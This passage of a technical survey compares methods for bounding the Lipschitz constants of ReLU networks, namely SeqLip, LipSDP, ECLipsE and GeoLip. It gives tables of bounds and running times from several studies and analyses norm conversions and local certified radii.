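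SeqLip's errors in this table come only partly from its treatment of masks. SeqLip bounds the global Euclidean constant, while the reference value is a local constant in another norm. To convert between the norms, Jordan and Dimakis multiply SeqLip's result by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for the digits. The ratio of the product to SeqLip's result is a fairer measure of SeqLip's gain, because the conversion scales both equally. This ratio is 1.4 for the digits and 5.5 for the synthetic data, or about 1.13 and 1.77 per activation layer.

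In another table, Jordan and Dimakis measure each perturbation by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For the digits, the product of norms is 11 times the exact constant, and SeqLip's estimate is 167 times. SeqLip can't really be looser than the product, but Jordan and Dimakis multiplied its result by 28 to convert between norms. No conversion factor is necessary, because the constant in this norm is the largest single entry of the gradient, which never exceeds the gradient's Euclidean length. Without the factor, SeqLip's estimate is about 6 times the exact constant.

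They also suggest a way to adapt SeqLip to a small region with little computation. Interval arithmetic can identify units that stay on or off throughout the region, and the search can then fix their slopes. This would remove many unreachable masks, though the rest of the search would still be greedy.

### SeqLip and LipSDP as depth grows

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and the method of Combettes and Pesquet. Its bounds were also close to ‖M_K … M_1‖, which is a lower bound on the formal constant, so LipSDP was close to the formal constant on these networks. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that LipSDP almost reaches the true constant, because they use the norm as a lower bound on L as well. But L may be smaller than the norm. For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), the norm is 2 and L is 1.

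The most detailed comparison of SeqLip and LipSDP is by Xu and Sivaranjani, who generated random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs and scaled each weight matrix to a random norm between 0.8 and 2.5. The results below are for networks with 10 units in each hidden layer.

| Weight layers | Product | SeqLip | LipSDP-Neuron | SeqLip's gain per activation layer | LipSDP's gain per activation layer |
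|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 105.7 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| 15 | 1,530 | 91.2 | 8.3 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 12,360 | 420 | 4.9 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| 25 | 564,727 | 2,206 | 26.2 | 1.26 | 1.52 |

SeqLip's gain of 1.19 to 1.30 per activation layer is close to the gains from 2018, although those came from trained networks. LipSDP's gain per layer is somewhat larger, and over 24 activation layers the difference compounds to a factor of 84.

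Most or all of this factor comes from cutting the network into brackets. SeqLip took half a second for five layers of 10 units and more than ten minutes for five layers of 20. An exhaustive search would explain the jump, since the number of masks per layer grows from about a thousand to about a million. If the search was exhaustive, the SeqLip figures are exact and exceed the formal constant only because of the cuts. LipSDP's bound is at least the formal constant, so dividing SeqLip's figure by LipSDP's gives a minimum for that excess. The excess is therefore at least a factor of 1.20 to 1.28 for each inner weight matrix, where the cuts are, which is about as much as SeqLip gains at each activation layer.

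Xu and Sivaranjani report that SeqLip fails on networks this small. That is fair for the exhaustive search, but Greedy SeqLip is much faster, taking 0.02 seconds for layers of up to 30 units in the comparison with LipMIP.

The method of Combettes and Pesquet was slightly looser than SeqLip at 5, 10 and 15 layers and exceeded the time limit at 20. GeoLip's figures were 2.4 to 2.8 times LipSDP-Neuron's for all twenty combinations of depth and width. Looseness in the relaxation would probably grow with depth, so the nearly constant ratio suggests that GeoLip's figures use a different norm, although Xu and Sivaranjani state that all the figures use the Euclidean norm. Measuring the input by its largest entry can raise the constant of a network with five inputs by a factor of up to √5 ≈ 2.24, and changing the output norm as well could explain the rest of the difference.

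### Solving the program one layer at a time

LipSDP's running time grows quickly with the size of the network. With 60 units per layer, Xu and Sivaranjani measured 28 seconds at 10 layers, 211 at 20 and 417 at 25. These timings grow roughly as the cube of the depth, although they describe the growth as exponential.

Their ECLipsE algorithms process the layers in order. Start with X_0 = I and set

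X_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k M_k X_{k−1}^{-1} M_kᵀ Λ_k,

where Λ_k again contains one weight per unit. As long as X_k has only positive eigenvalues, every difference z_k that an input difference d can produce satisfies z_kᵀ X_k z_k ≤ ‖d‖². The matrix X_k therefore describes an ellipsoid that contains all possible differences at layer k. The last ellipsoid gives the bound

L² ≤ ‖M_K X_{K−1}^{-1} M_Kᵀ‖.

This follows from the same inequality that LipSDP uses, which for layer k is z_kᵀ Λ_k z_k ≤ z_kᵀ Λ_k M_k z_{k−1}. The right-hand side is at most ¼ z_kᵀ Λ_k M_k X_{k−1}^{-1} M_kᵀ Λ_k z_k + z_{k−1}ᵀ X_{k−1} z_{k−1}, and moving the first term to the left gives z_kᵀ X_k z_k ≤ z_{k−1}ᵀ X_{k−1} z_{k−1}.

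At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for the weights that would give the best bound if the network ended with the next weight matrix. This choice ignores all later layers, so the final bound can be looser than LipSDP's. The bound is always valid, unlike Greedy SeqLip's estimate.

A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single weight per layer and computes it without a solver. Setting the weight to 2/s, where s = ‖M_k X_{k−1}^{-1} M_kᵀ‖, makes every eigenvalue of X_k at least 1/s. Repeating this through all the layers gives a bound no larger than the product of the layer norms.

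| Method | 25 layers of 60 units | Time | 70 layers of 120 units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 106,596 | – | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | 417 s | 32,328 (in pieces) | 1,604 s |
| ECLipsE | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 270 | 0.05 s | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.6 s |

For the larger network, Xu and Sivaranjani split LipSDP's problem into pieces of 10 layers and multiplied the results. This loosened the bounds, as a comparison with GLipSDP, another solver they tested, shows. GLipSDP returned exactly the same bounds as LipSDP-Neuron on the smaller networks and could handle up to 70 layers of 60 units without splitting. The split version's bounds were 2.2 times as high as GLipSDP's at 30 layers and 8.8 times as high at 70, a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 for each cut.

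The main contribution of the 2025 work is a local version for inputs within a ball. It bounds how far each unit's input can move from its value at the centre of the ball, which narrows the range of possible slopes. A unit that stays on or off throughout the ball has a fixed slope. On a network with 5 layers of 128 units, the product of norms was 67.0. The local bound was 12.2 for a radius of 5, 1.6 for a radius of 0.2 and 0.235 for a radius of 0.0016. The last figure equals, to three digits, the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so no method could improve on it noticeably.

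Xu and Sivaranjani also measured certified radii for 20 MNIST images on a regularised network with three hidden layers of 128 units. On average, their local bounds gave radii 6.14 times as large as the product of norms did. Much of that improvement didn't depend on restricting the bounds to small balls. On balls of radius 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, compared with 236.4 for the product, and this difference alone makes the certified radius 3.94 times as large. Smaller balls contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6.
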